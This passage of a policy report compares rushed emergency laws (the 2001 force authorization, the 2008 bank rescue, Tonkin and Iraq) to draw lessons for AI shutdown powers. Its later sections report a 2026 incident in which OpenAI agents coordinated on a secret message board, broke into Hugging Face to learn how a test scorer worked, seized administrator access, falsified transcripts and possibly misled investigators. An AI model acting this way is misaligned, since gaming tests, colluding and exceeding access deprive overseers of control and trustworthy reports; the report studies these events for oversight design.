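The change on future threats was by far the most important. The word "and" in the draft gave the president a second power, in addition to responding to the attacks. Bush could have bombed a group with no connection to 11 September because he expected it to attack the United States one day. The word "aggression" would also have covered hostile acts by ordinary armies. The Congressional Research Service concluded that he could apparently have attacked any nation, group or individual in the world, indefinitely,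 without asking Congress again. In the enacted law, prevention is the purpose of using force rather than a separate power, and the targets must have some link to the September attacks.

One change clarified the text rather than narrowing it. The draft, read literally, covered those who had "harbored" the attacks, which makes little sense. The final wording clearly covers a government that sheltered the attackers, even if it had no part in planning the attacks.

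Some of the rejected language also survived in a weaker form, in a new preamble clause stating that the president has constitutional authority to "deter and prevent" international terrorism. Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, worried that readers might mistake this for a new grant of power. Courts do not treat a preamble as granting powers, but when Bush signed the law, he cited the clause as recognition of authority he already had. The negotiators also kept a clause from the draft that begins "in light of the threat" and has no main verb.

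### The words "in the United States"

Four years later, the Bush administration was arguing that the 2001 law allowed it to wiretap Americans without warrants. In a newspaper article reprinted as *Congress didn't give Bush right to spy*, Daschle wrote that the White House had made one more request minutes before the Senate voted. It asked him to insert "in the United States and" after "appropriate force". He refused because he thought the words would give the president sweeping powers at home, potentially against citizens.

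The official record of the debate does not mention this request, and Daschle was taking sides in a political fight when he described it. His account is still plausible, because Government Executive had already reported on 13 September that the draft preamble, which mentions protecting citizens "both at home and abroad", had raised concern that it could give the president new domestic powers. That phrase stayed in the law.

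Daschle argued that the administration would not have asked for the words if it had thought the law already covered action at home. That doesn't quite follow, since a careful lawyer may ask for explicit words just to remove doubt. The law also does not mention Daschle's refusal or specify where the president may use force, so a reader unaware of the negotiations could not tell that Congress had meant to exclude the United States.

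### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 in response to the Vietnam War. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. Government Executive's *Senate passes legislation authorizing Bush to retaliate* (2001) called the 2001 authorization's reference to the resolution a key change, and Senator John Warner said the reference would ensure enough consultation.

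By declaring that the new law was the authorization the 1973 War Powers Resolution requires, Congress removed the resolution's 60-day limit on using force against anyone the law covers. Congress kept the resolution's duty to report, but presidents since 1973 had regarded the resolution as unconstitutional, and Bush said on signing the law that he maintained that position. In his first report, sent on 24 September, Bush said that he could not yet predict the scope or duration of the deployments, and Byrd complained that the report lacked detail. Tierney's amendment would have created a separate duty to report in a law that Bush himself had requested.

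### What the law left open

The law lets the president determine who was responsible for the attacks. It does not name al-Qaeda, Afghanistan or anyone else, sets no standard of evidence, and does not require him to publish his findings or show them to Congress. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, acknowledged in the Congressional Record's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) that Congress was authorizing force before anyone knew for certain who was behind the attacks. He called this a demonstration of faith in the government's ability to find out.

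Earlier authorizations had covered nations, whether named or not. The 2001 authorization was the first to also cover "organizations" and "persons". This made sense for a terrorist network but made the enemy harder to define, because a network can split, merge or change its name. The text does not specify whether a group that joins the enemy later is also a target, and presidents have since cited the law for strikes on ISIS in Nigeria.

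Feingold raised a similar problem about states that hosted terrorists. He wanted the government to distinguish between those that had sheltered them knowingly and those that had done so through carelessness, but the law says only "harbored".

A hurried law on an AI attack could leave the same gaps. Suppose Congress let the president shut down any system he determined had taken part in an attack on the power grid, and any company that had harboured it. Officials would soon have to decide whether the law covered the developer's next model, a copy that a stranger had retrained, or a cloud provider that had hosted the system without knowing what it was doing. The drafters could settle most of those questions in the law, even if they might not be able to name the system three days after the attack.

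### Yes votes for different laws

Several senators who voted yes said the text was narrow. Levin said it was "not a broad authorization" against people who had no part in the attacks. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it gave no "blanket approval" for action against others in the name of fighting terrorism. He told reporters it should not become an excuse to invade a country with no direct link to 11 September.

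Other supporters described a resolution closer to the White House draft. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House International Relations Committee, said it would enable the president to eradicate terrorism "root and branch". Senator Edward Kennedy said it authorized force against those involved in the attacks. He said it also authorized "all appropriate steps to prevent future acts of terrorism", which is roughly the power the negotiators had just removed.

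Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was more exact, saying that the law gave the president "wide latitude" against those responsible and did not limit how long he could fight them, according to the Congressional Record. He and Levin were both right, because the law requires a fairly narrow connection to the September 2001 attacks but is very broad in almost every other respect.

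These differences mattered more than usual because no committee report explained them. On 1 October Byrd read the White House draft into the record so that readers could at least see what Congress had rejected. He complained that the lack of debate before the vote would make it hard to tell what Congress had intended.

### Barbara Lee's vote

Barbara Lee, a California Democrat in her second term, cast the only vote against the authorization. She thought the attacks should be answered, but she objected to the wording. At a meeting of House Democrats on 13 September, after the White House had dropped the power to pre-empt aggression from the draft, she said the new version was still "too broad" and "open-ended". She remembered colleagues nodding. Many of them were thinking of the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of 1964, which Congress passed after reports of attacks on two American ships. President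 Johnson later cited its broad wording to defend his conduct of the Vietnam War.

Lee also objected to the timing. She had trained as a psychiatric social worker and believed that people should not make big decisions while they are grieving and afraid. But she also wanted to support the president, and she was undecided until Friday's service at the cathedral, where a clergyman prayed that "as we act, we not become the evil we deplore". She told Radiolab that she knew at that moment how she would vote.

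### What more time might have changed

The negotiators achieved a good deal in a day and a half. They kept Congress's approval tied to one set of attacks, and in 2002 the administration sought a separate authorization for Iraq, which it might not have needed if Congress had passed the administration's first draft.

However, lack of time is a poor explanation for some of the gaps. On the same morning, the Senate voted 96–0 for Byrd's $40 billion spending bill, which withheld $20 billion until Congress passed another law. Another $10 billion could not be spent until 15 days after the budget office sent Congress a plan, and the office had to report quarterly on how the money was used. Congress could evidently write reporting requirements in three days, and the House rejected one for the use of force when Tierney proposed it.

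Members may have been unwilling to restrict the commander in chief that week. Levin told the Senate on 1 October that he had removed a disputed missile-defence provision from another bill, partly to avoid showing disunity in public. A few more hours would not have made members more willing, though a few weeks might have.

Congress probably could have taken more time. Gephardt, Feingold and the White House press secretary all suggested that Bush could respond to the attacks without a new law, and the invasion of Afghanistan did not begin until October. Within days of signing, Bush named Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda and the Taliban in an address to Congress. If Congress had waited for that speech, it could have named them too and required the president to return to Congress before adding anyone else. It could also have defined "harbored" and said whether the law applied inside the United States.

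A longer negotiation could also have produced a broader law. Biden said some members of both chambers wanted a more "expansive" grant, and according to Daschle, the White House was asking for more until the last minute.

Byrd thought that even a few hours of searching debate might have produced a clearer text. The House debated for several hours that Friday and made no changes, though its members had little chance to make any. Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, would have preferred a narrower power aimed only at the guilty, but he voted yes, calling the resolution "the only option we are offered".

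## The 2008 bank rescue law, from a three-page request to enactment

In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for power to buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from financial companies. Members rewrote the Treasury's three-page draft, the House rejected the result, and party leaders added to it until enough members would vote for it. The president signed the law, which set up the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), 15 days after officials first briefed congressional leaders. Congress had needed about half that time to act after the attacks of 2001.

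### The Treasury's draft

The default rate on American mortgages rose from under 3 percent in 2005 to over 8 percent in 2008 (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009, *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*). Banks and insurers that held securities backed by those mortgages lost heavily. Congress had prepared for part of the crisis through a housing law signed on 30 July 2008, which gave the Treasury standby authority to buy shares or debt in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support much of the mortgage market. The Treasury took over both in September without a new vote.

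It had no such power over banks. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September, and the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day. On Wednesday a few large money market funds, which savers had treated as almost risk-free, reported losses. On Thursday evening Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told congressional leaders they needed a law quickly.

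Congress had a draft by Saturday. The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy such assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose. The draft required him to consider market stability and protecting taxpayers, but it had no rules on what to pay or which companies to help. It would also have let him hire contractors without following the laws on public contracts.

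The $700 billion was a limit on what the Treasury could hold at any one time. If it had bought $700 billion of assets and then sold $200 billion of them, it could have bought another $200 billion.

Section 8 drew the most criticism. Under it, the secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". If Paulson had rescued one bank and let its rival fail, the rival probably could not have sued, even if he had ignored the few conditions in the law. The draft would still have ended the secretary's power to make new purchases after two years and required him to report to Congress within three months and twice a year after that.

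### What Congress added

According to Willkie's *U.S. Bailout Plan Update* (2008), senators had a counter-draft by Monday 22 September, and on Sunday 28 September the news media reported a tentative deal between congressional leaders and the administration. The table compares the Treasury's draft with the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*.

| | Treasury draft, 20 September | Law, 3 October |
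|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion at once, $100 billion more if the president certified a need, and the last $350 billion 15 days after he sent Congress a plan, unless Congress blocked it by law |
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Mortgage-related assets and "any other financial instrument" the secretary found necessary |
| Court review | None | Courts could overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions but could rarely issue injunctions |
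| Reports to Congress | After three months, then every six months | After 60 days, then every 30 days |
| Publication of prices | Not required | Within two business days |
| Oversight bodies | None | A board of officials, a special inspector general, a congressional panel and Congress's own auditors |
| Public share in profits | Not required | Most sellers had to give the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price |
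| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits at companies that sold assets to the Treasury |
| End of the power | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2009, or up to two years after enactment if the secretary extended it |

Some of these safeguards were weaker than they look. One of the oversight board's five members was the treasury secretary, who would be reviewing his own decisions. Congress gave itself a fast-track procedure for a joint resolution blocking the last $350 billion, but the president could veto it. The Senate rejected one such resolution in January 2009.

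The secretary also kept most of his discretion over individual deals. The draft released on 28 September still let him choose which assets to buy and how to price them, as Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Bailout Bill Leaves Pricing Questions Wide Open* (2008) reported. Negotiators had little basis for setting prices themselves because nobody knew what many of these assets were worth.

### The defeat and the second vote

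On Monday 29 September the House voted 220–198 to take up the bill, according to Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 1846* (2008), so procedure was no longer an obstacle. The House then defeated the bill by 228 votes to 205, although President Bush and the leaders of both parties had asked members to pass it. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted no, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). The bill was unpopular, and members faced an election in five weeks.

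Share prices had been falling all morning. ABC News' *Stocks Have Miserable Day After House Vote* (2008) reported that they fell much faster once it was clear, by about 1:40 p.m., that the bill would fail. The Dow Jones index closed down 778 points, or 7 percent, its largest one-day point loss up to then. American shares lost about $1.2 trillion in value that day, according to The Canberra Times' *US$700b bailout deal voted down*.

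Leaders left the bank rescue largely unchanged but made two main additions. They temporarily raised the federal guarantee on bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor and attached up to $150 billion of unrelated tax breaks for individuals and businesses.

The Senate went first this time. It put the text into a House bill about mental-health benefits, required 60 votes for passage, and passed the bill 74–25 on the evening of Wednesday 1 October. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008) shows that both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, voted for it. On Friday the House accepted the Senate's version 263–171, with 172 Democrats and 91 Republicans in favour, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*. Bush signed it the same day.

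### Who voted for it

Between the two House votes, 58 members switched from no to yes and one switched from yes to no. Mian and colleagues compared the votes with each member's past voting record, campaign contributions and district.

Contributions from the financial industry, including insurance and real estate, were associated with support for the law. A representative who had received about 2.6 times as much as a comparable colleague in an average election cycle was roughly 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The money may have influenced votes, or the industry may simply have given to members who already agreed with it. To separate the two explanations, the economists looked at 24 members who were not running again and no longer needed contributions, and found almost no connection between the contributions these members had received and how they voted. This suggests that the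 money influenced votes, but the group is small, and retiring members may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Members who had voted no on Monday were more likely to switch if their districts had high mortgage default rates or many people working in finance. Democrats were also more likely to switch if their districts had many households earning over $200,000, the group with the most money in shares. The economists suggest that Monday's crash led constituents who had lost money to press for a rescue.

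That is plausible, but by Friday members also had a different bill, which included tax breaks and had already passed the Senate by a wide margin. The voting data cannot show how many of the 58 would have switched for any one of these reasons.

Conservative members were less likely to vote yes on either day and less likely to switch. Contributions also influenced them much less. The economists conclude that some legislators will oppose government intervention on principle even in a severe crisis. Some people oppose regulating AI for similar reasons, so a disaster might win over fewer opponents of a shutdown power than its supporters expect.

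### Bank shares and loans to carmakers

Congress had debated a plan to buy troubled mortgage assets. On 13 October, ten days after the signing, news emerged that the Treasury would buy shares in banks instead, and by mid-November Paulson had dropped the original plan. Selling new shares to the Treasury gives a bank more capital to absorb its losses, while selling a mortgage security at its market price only swaps the security for cash of equal value.

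The law allowed this through the second half of its definition of "troubled assets". The secretary could buy any financial instrument if he first consulted Bernanke, found that the purchase was necessary for financial stability, and sent that finding to the relevant committees in writing, but he did not need their consent. Members who studied the definition could have seen that the law covered much more than mortgages, but the program's name and most of the debate would have given them little sign of this.

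The loans to carmakers stretched the law further. In December the House passed a bill to lend about $14 billion to General Motors and Chrysler, which were running out of cash, but cloture failed in the Senate. On 19 December Bush announced that he would lend them TARP money. The law allowed purchases only from a "financial institution", which it defined as "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks, credit unions, securities dealers and insurers. These examples are all financial companies, and a carmaker is not one in any ordinary sense, but the administration could argue that "any institution" covered carmakers too. Over time the Treasury put $80 billion into the car industry.

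Bush approved loans to the carmakers only days after the Senate had blocked a bill to help them, but unlike Truman in the steel case, he could point to a recent statute with very broad wording. The loans may have saved many jobs during a recession, but Congress had considered lending the money and had not agreed to it.

Drafters of an AI emergency law would face the same choice. Suppose Congress let an official suspend frontier models and "any other system" he found necessary. That clause would help if the danger came from an unexpected kind of software, but it might also let him shut down a cloud provider or a messaging service that no member had in mind. In 2008 the only checks on such a clause were consultation and a letter to Congress. A stronger check could let the official act at once but require confirmation within 30 days for any use outside the listed categories.

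### Cost and oversight

Congress reduced TARP's maximum from $700 billion to $475 billion in 2010. The last TARP investment was repaid in September 2023, fifteen years after the law passed. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) put the final cost at $31 billion out of $444 billion disbursed.

| Use | Disbursed | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | $245 billion | Gain of $24 billion |
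| AIG | $68 billion | Cost of $15 billion |
| Carmakers | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
| Investment partnerships | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| Help for homeowners | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

The money for homeowners was mostly grants that they did not have to repay, so nearly all of it counts as a cost. The Treasury Department says these programmes helped more than 3.3 million homeowners. Running TARP cost another $2.1 billion, which the table does not include.

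HousingWire's *COP and Treasury spar over TARP's final verdict* reports that the budget office had first expected a loss of $356 billion. It describes the final cost as close to the low end of what seemed possible in 2008, when the government took on substantial risk. The outcome therefore doesn't prove that the Treasury paid fair prices. The Congressional Oversight Panel, one of the bodies the law created, estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets then worth about $176 billion. Most of the banks recovered, and the government still made money on them.

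In its final report, the panel noted that the United States had avoided a second Great Depression but gave TARP only part of the credit, and it offered little praise for how the Treasury had run the programme. A Treasury official replied that TARP had done what it was meant to do. *Financial Audit* (2023), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found the programme's 2023 accounts accurate and its financial controls effective. That finding does not show whether the Treasury made good deals.

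Oversight also started later than the spending. The Senate did not confirm the special inspector general until December 2008, after the Treasury had bought shares in dozens of banks. The inspector general could still investigate fraud and recommend changes, but it was too late to influence the terms of the largest early deals.

The law's limits on executive pay needed correcting within months. The original section had separate rules for companies that sold assets directly and those that sold them at auction, but the Treasury soon gave up on buying the assets. Congress replaced the section on 17 February 2009, 137 days after the law took effect. The new rules banned most bonuses for senior executives and at least the next 20 highest-paid employees at the largest recipients, according to the official code published by GPO. They exempted bonuses that companies already owed under contracts signed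 by 11 February. This was quick for a legislative correction, and public anger and a new president helped.

### Did the delay help?

Share prices fell by $1.2 trillion on 29 September, and this is the usual evidence that delay was harmful. Investors clearly wanted the bill to pass. But prices recovered part of the loss the next day, before Congress had passed anything, and the Dow fell by about 18 percent in the week after Bush signed the law. A yes vote on 29 September would probably have prevented that day's crash, but it is hard to believe it would have prevented the larger fall that followed.

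The Treasury was not ready to use the money immediately. It made its first payments to banks on 28 October, 25 days after the signing, so passing the law four days earlier might not have delivered any money sooner. The bill's initial defeat could still have done harm if doubts that Congress would act made lenders more reluctant to lend to one another.

The case that delay improved the law is strong for the early negotiations. Between 20 and 28 September, Congress replaced the Treasury's short draft, which barred court review, with a bill that added instalments, warrants and independent oversight. Because of the instalments, Bush left office with half of the $700 billion unspent, and the incoming Obama administration decided how to use it. The warrants gave taxpayers a share in the banks' recovery.

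The four days after the defeat are harder to defend. The higher deposit guarantee probably helped discourage customers from withdrawing money from weak banks. But the tax breaks had little to do with the crisis, and at up to $150 billion they may have cost nearly five times as much as TARP. Nearly all the safeguards were already in the bill that the House rejected. If the House had passed that bill on 29 September, Congress would have kept most of the benefit of the negotiations, avoided the tax breaks, and been able to vote on the deposit guarantee separately.

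## Deciding on the executive's account of events

In a crisis, the officials who ask a legislature for a new power usually hold most of the evidence that they need it. Congress relied on the executive in 2001, when it let the president determine who had carried out the September attacks, and in 2008, when Paulson and Bernanke warned that the financial system was in danger. Both accounts were broadly right. But in 1964 and 2002, Congress authorized the use of force based on accounts that were badly wrong.

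### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer patrolling the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute (2008) has no doubt that the attack happened. South Vietnamese crews in American-supplied boats had been secretly raiding the North's coast. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the US ambassador in a classified cable that the incident was "directly related" to the North's efforts to resist those raids. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara nevertheless assured the Senate that the navy's activities had no connection with South Vietnamese operations. His statement was true in the narrow sense that different officers ran the patrols and the raids, but it hid the likely reason for the attack.

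Two days later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), pieced together what officials in Washington knew and when. The NSA intercepts foreign communications.

| 4 August 1964 (Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | The Pentagon hears that the destroyers are under attack |
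| By 2:00 p.m. | President Johnson approves air strikes on North Vietnam |
| About 2:00 p.m. | Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, calls to say that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" |
| 2:33 p.m. | The NSA issues a translated message that seems to confirm a battle |
| About 5:00 p.m. | McNamara and the military chiefs conclude that the attack took place |
| Late evening | Johnson announces the strikes on television |

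Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, had reported within an hour of the shooting that the action left "many doubts". He and his officers realized that their sonar operators had mistaken the noise of the ships' own sharp turns for torpedoes. McNamara and the chiefs weighed five pieces of evidence that afternoon, but two came from the same NSA translation.

Hanyok found that no second attack had taken place. The North Vietnamese navy spent that night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. The NSA had combined two unrelated messages into one translation, and it left nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its later reports on the incident. Johnson and McNamara were therefore relying on a selective account themselves, though they also discounted doubts that did reach them. In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (NSA, 2005), the NSA's policy director found the case against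 a second attack convincing but challenged other parts of the study. Hanyok defended the study in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

Congress knew almost none of this. Officials had drafted a resolution on Southeast Asia that spring, and Johnson had held it back in June. After the strikes he asked Congress for one, and on 7 August the House passed it 416–0 and the Senate 88–2. The resolution supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted to add that Congress hoped to avoid a wider war. William Fulbright, who was managing the resolution in the Senate, agreed that this was Johnson's policy but refused the amendment because the two chambers would then have had to reconcile their texts. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971.

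According to HistoryNet, several senators disputed the administration's account at the time but could not inspect the intercepts. In 1968 McNamara still told Fulbright's committee that the intercepts were "unimpeachable". The NSA did not release Hanyok's study until December 2005. The National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, says senior officials had resisted releasing it because they feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

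### Iraq

Congress had longer to consider Iraq. The White House sent a draft resolution on 19 September 2002, and the final votes came on 10 and 11 October. But the administration had not asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written assessment, of Iraq's weapons, so two Democratic senators, Richard Durbin and Bob Graham, requested one in early September. Estimates often take months, but the agencies compiled this one in weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* reported that the CIA delivered it on 1 October, the evening before a Senate committee hearing.

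Senators then had about ten days to read more than 90 pages, which they could do only in a secure room. Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told PolitiFact that the estimate contained "vigorous dissents", especially about aluminium tubes that the administration cited as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Department of Energy thought Iraq probably wanted the tubes for something else. Only six senators read the whole estimate, according to The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure*, though that number comes from one senator's recollection in a 2005 television interview. Many others relied on briefings. WUSF's *Graham* (2007) reports that Graham said the estimate prompted his vote against the war.

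According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the agencies had started work on an unclassified paper in May, before any senator asked for an estimate, and they published it on 4 October with most of the caveats removed. The public paper left out the words "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", which began the classified estimate's judgement on chemical weapons.

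Three days later President Bush said in a speech that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to make bombs and poisons. He did not mention that the claim came from al-Qaeda captives. The same day, CIA director George Tenet released some contrary evidence at Graham's request, including an intelligence official's judgment that Iraq was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future.

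The House approved the authorization to use force against Iraq by 296–133 and the Senate by 77–23. After the invasion in March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the major judgements in the October 2002 intelligence estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Congress repealed the authorization in the annual defence law in December 2025.

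More time did produce more opposition, with 156 votes against the authorization compared with two in 1964. But both sides relied mainly on the same agencies' evidence. Senators could have learned from the dissents that experts disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme, but the agencies largely agreed, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The best independent source was the United Nations, whose inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and did not return until late November 2002. Even if Congress had debated for a few more weeks that October, it would not have had the inspectors' later findings.

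### Four failures and possible remedies

| What went wrong | 1964 | 2002 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central claim was false | There was no second attack | Iraq had no stockpiles | A second vote after somebody independent has checked |
| Officials left out doubts | Congress did not see Herrick's messages | The public paper omitted caveats | Access to the original reports |
| Few members saw secret evidence | The intercepts stayed inside the executive | Most senators did not read the estimate | Technical staff who work for Congress and can read it for members |
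| Voting no was politically risky | American aircraft had already struck | Elections were less than a month away | A narrow, temporary power that cautious members can support |

Access to the original reports would have helped most in 1964. A senator with Herrick's messages could have seen within a day that the commander on the spot was unsure. The intercepts were harder to interpret, because a senator would have needed someone who could read Vietnamese and knew how the navy's radio traffic worked. Congress would have needed its own specialists, or at least the right to question the NSA's analysts directly.

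Secrecy also has a real purpose. Four days before the Senate vote, Tenet wrote to Graham that he did not want to give Saddam Hussein "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities" (CIA, 2002). Cleared staff can reduce this problem without publishing anything. But agencies also keep secrets longer than they need to. In June 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA released a copy of the estimate with text on only 14 of its 93 pages (National Security Archive, 2004).

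Some members of Congress did propose a second vote on Iraq. Representative John Spratt and Senator Carl Levin each offered a version of the authorization that allowed force if the UN Security Council approved it and otherwise required the president to come back to Congress. The House rejected Spratt's version 270 to 155, and the Senate rejected Levin's 75 to 24. A second vote in March 2003 would have come after nearly four months of inspections that had found no stockpiles. Congress might still have authorized force, because by then the United States had sent a large army to the region and a refusal would have meant bringing it home.

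A second vote suits an AI shutdown better than a war because a shutdown is easier to reverse. If the executive's account turns out to be wrong, officials can let the company switch the model back on, as they did with Fable 5 after 18 days. Customers would still have lost the service in the meantime, so the evidence for the first order matters too. But a legislator who doubts the account could support a 60-day order without deciding on a permanent power.

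### When the company holds the logs

In the Tonkin and Iraq cases, the executive at least had the evidence. After an AI incident, the developer may control most of it, and officials may know little more than legislators do. The Hugging Face breach shows how long outsiders can wait for a reliable account.

| Date (2026) | Days from OpenAI's disclosure | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | −5 | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an AI agent |
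| 21 July | 0 | OpenAI says its models were responsible and wanted the solutions to a test |
| 28 July | 7 | OpenAI adds that the models used accounts on four other services |
| 29 July | 8 | Hugging Face publishes technical evidence from its own systems |
| 5 August | 15 | OpenAI describes the agents' secret message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI and independent investigators publish their reports |

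OpenAI (2026) correctly took responsibility in its first account but did not mention the message board or how many agents had taken part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

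They also revised the motive. OpenAI had said all the evidence suggested the models were hunting for test solutions. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make their answers look legitimate.

OpenAI disclosed in its own report of 26 August that it had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline and tightened access. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

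When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, they could not have known any of this. That day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident (Fortune, 2026). Between 21 July and 26 August, Congress could have asked Hugging Face to confirm that the intrusion was real and to show what the attackers had taken, but Congress had no independent way to check how many agents were involved, why they had attacked, or what OpenAI's staff had known in June.

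Those gaps would have mattered to anyone drafting a law. A drafter working from the first account might have concentrated on keeping a single model inside its test environment. Knowing about 27 June might have led them to also require companies to halt a test and notify the government when agents began to coordinate without permission. But OpenAI's basic admission was fairly safe to rely on, because the company had little to gain from making it up. That admission would have been enough to justify ordering OpenAI to preserve its logs, and perhaps creating a short-term shutdown power.

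Officials who want a power may exaggerate a danger that a developer has reason to play down. In June, Lutnick shut down two models without showing members of Congress his technical evidence, which left Congress with the opposite problem from the one it had in July.

### How independent the investigation was

The three investigators had much better access than any member of Congress, but on terms they had to agree with OpenAI:

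- OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July.
- The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response.
- They could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in.

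The complete records made a large difference. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a set of 1,196, and they significantly expanded and revised the report. A legislature that accepted the first batch would have understood the events less well and might not have known it.

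Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for three people to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently to test whether they could, whereas a senator who obtained Herrick's messages in 1964 could have assumed that Herrick wrote them.

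According to The Decoder, METR thinks outsiders can investigate thoroughly only if they can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In August the investigators had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model.

### Who could check for Congress

Congress can compel a company to produce records, but its early requests relied on cooperation. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September, with answers due by 1 October. He drew on the independent report but complained that its investigators could not question the main model. He also accused OpenAI of knowingly letting rogue agents continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points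 out that the investigators had not examined when OpenAI learned of the problem. OpenAI's own account of 27 June gives the accusation some support, but also suggests that the staff who saw the alert did not grasp how serious it was.

OpenAI answered senators' inquiries by pointing to the report it had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. California's attorney general went further and issued a subpoena at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Federal Trade Commission also sent subpoenas, to OpenAI and Anthropic, on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

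On 18 November, Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres proposed a permanent investigator, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Under their bill, the board would look for the causes of major incidents and recommend changes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would have no enforcement power and could not assign legal blame, which might make companies more willing to talk to it.

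But the board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Under Lieu's bill, that department's secretary would issue the shutdown orders. If the secretary asked Congress to extend an order, members would be relying on investigators from the secretary's own department. Another bill introduced that day would recruit AI specialists for the same agency, not for Congress.

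Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. It still has the Government Accountability Office, which answers to legislators and employs some technologists. A small team there could check the executive's account if a law gave it the right to copy a developer's logs within days and to run the models involved under secure conditions. If it couldn't run the models, it would have to accept the developer's description of them, as the investigators did in August.

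Such a team would also need time. The August investigators published 28 days after reaching their agreement with OpenAI and 36 days after the company's first account. If Congress had granted a 30-day shutdown power on 21 July, it would have had to vote on an extension six days before their report came out. A 60-day power would have left members more than three weeks to read it.

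## Voting on bills that members have not read

Legislators in a hurry may have to trust the executive about what a bill says as well as about the emergency. On 9 March 1933, both chambers of Congress passed a banking bill that most members knew only from hearing a clerk read it aloud. On 12 October 2001, the House passed an anti-terrorism bill that many members had first seen that morning.

### The banking law of March 1933

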